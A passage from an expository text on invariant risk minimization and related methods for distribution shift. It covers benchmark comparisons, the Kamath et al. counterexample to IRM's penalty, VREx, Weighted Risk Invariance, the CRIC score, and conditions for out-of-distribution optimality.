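IRM beat pooled training on two tasks and lost on four. Its lead of about three points in predicting hospital deaths is hard to interpret, because the pooled score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs. Yao and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently better than pooled training. They add that invariance methods also sometimes did worse on WILDS, an earlier collection of ten datasets from applications such as medical imaging and land use.

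The design was unfavorable to IRM. Overlapping windows share many records, so the environments differ less. For the two hospital tasks, the training data contained only two three-year periods. Yao and colleagues also chose the settings using held-out records from the training periods, where unstable relations still hold. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these windows and tuning rules than against using time to define environments.

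Benchmarks also can't show how often a natural split matters, because their makers choose tasks where it does. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) includes only tasks where well-tuned standard models perform significantly differently in the new environment, and Wild-Time required a substantial drop in performance.

Results from 2025 on real splits are mixed. Anchor regression slightly improved predictions on some of Londschien and colleagues' intensive-care databases but not on others. On stock returns, Gu and colleagues' regularization clearly beat pooled training, but DRIG did worse than pooled training on the same split, so the method can matter as much as the split.

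### When a penalty fails on a valid split

Poor predictions after training are not enough to show that a split is bad. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that training with IRM's practical penalty can fail to find the right predictor even with suitable environments and unlimited data.

Their example reduces the colored digits to two signals, each either 1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label Y in 10% of images everywhere. Color disagrees in 20% of images in one training environment and 25% in the other. The exact IRM constraint leads to a predictor that uses only shape and predicts 0.8 or −0.8. With squared error, however, the practical penalty is zero whenever the predictions φ satisfy

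$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2]=\mathbb{E}[\varphi Y]$$

in each environment. This is one equation per environment, whereas the exact constraint compares the average Y at every value of the prediction.

Let a be the prediction when shape and color both indicate 1, and b the prediction when only shape does, with the signs reversed for the opposite images. If color disagrees with the label in a share β of images, the equation becomes

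$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)=a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in β, so any a and b that satisfy the equation for two values of β satisfy it for all of them. One solution is the shape-only predictor, a = b = 0.8. Another is a ≈ 0.956 and b ≈ 0.294, which uses color and has lower training error, so IRM selects it. When color disagrees with the label in 90% of images, half the mean squared error is 0.38 for this predictor, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.18 for shape alone. Adding more environments of the same kind changes the selection only if it moves the average β to between about 0.29 and 0.71.

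A calibration check would catch this failure. For any trained model, the analyst can group records with similar predictions and compare their average outcomes between environments. Here, images for which the model predicts 0.294 have an average label of 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second.

With limited data, sampling error can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues imitated this error by changing the percentages by at most half a point in three environments where IRM finds the right predictor. After the change, only a predictor that always predicts zero made the penalty exactly zero. A penalty that is too strong for the sample size can therefore ruin a good model.

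Other penalties fail when the invariant features shift. VREx, for example, penalizes differences between the environments' average errors. If a model is wrong for 10% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases at both hospitals P and Q, its average error is 14% at P and 26% at Q, because Q has more severe cases. VREx therefore penalizes a correct model, even though the relation is the same at both hospitals.

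*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by weighting each record according to how common its invariant features are in the other environment. The weighted error at P is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.064. It is the same at Q, so the penalty is zero. In practice the algorithm has to learn the invariant features and their frequencies together, and Wong and colleagues cannot guarantee that it converges.

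The test of the idea used colored digits, where some digits have noisier labels than others. In the second column, the mix of digits also differs between environments.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| VREx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

On five real image benchmarks from DomainBed, the differences were much smaller. Weighted risk invariance averaged 62.5%, pooled training 62.0%, VREx 61.0% and IRM 60.1%. IRM averaged less than pooled training because of one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 22.7% and pooled training scored 33.5%. Wong and colleagues used data from the test environment to choose the models, so an analyst without such data should expect lower scores.

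Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose scoring the learned representation directly. The score compares the average prediction in one environment with that in another, after reweighting the second environment's records to resemble those in the first. Lower is better, and pooled training scores 1. A constant representation scores a perfect 0, so Tang and Liu advise weighing the score against accuracy.

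Their estimate has a more serious weakness because it uses one fitted predictor for all environments. In a large sample, reweighting makes the averages of any fixed function agree, whether or not the representation is invariant. The estimate may then reflect mostly sampling noise. Fitting the final predictor separately in each environment would avoid this, although opposite differences could still cancel in the averages. The calibration check is more informative because it compares outcomes at each level of the prediction.

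### From the training environments to new ones

A model can pass every check on the training environments and still fail in the next one. Kamath and colleagues prove that an invariance can hold across infinitely many training environments but not in others. In their construction, the environments change continuously with one parameter, but the direction of change differs outside the training range. Similarly, a hospital's prescribing policy might drift for years and then change abruptly under a new guideline.

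They also prove that almost any two different environments reveal every invariance that the exact IRM constraint can detect, under two conditions. The predictors and the outcome must take finitely many values, and the environments must depend on the parameter through an analytic function, one whose behavior over a small range determines it everywhere. The colored digits meet the second condition because their probabilities change linearly with β. An analyst with hospital or market records rarely has grounds to assume it.

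Finding the right invariances may not be enough either. In another of their examples, two predictors are invariant in every environment. One always has a loss of 0.47, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, which has a higher loss than the first wherever θ is positive.

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) gives conditions under which the exact IRM solution has the smallest possible worst-case error. Every relation that is invariant in training must be invariant everywhere. The training data must cover all values of the invariant features. The representation must have more dimensions than the invariant features, and if Y is a number, its distribution given those features must be continuous.

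The analyst controls the dimensions of the representation and can partly check coverage by comparing a new hospital's patients with those in training, before anyone knows the new patients' outcomes. No check on the training data can establish that invariances found in training hold everywhere, because that includes environments nobody has seen. Outcomes from a new environment can reveal a failure there, and Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation sample from the target environment helped considerably.
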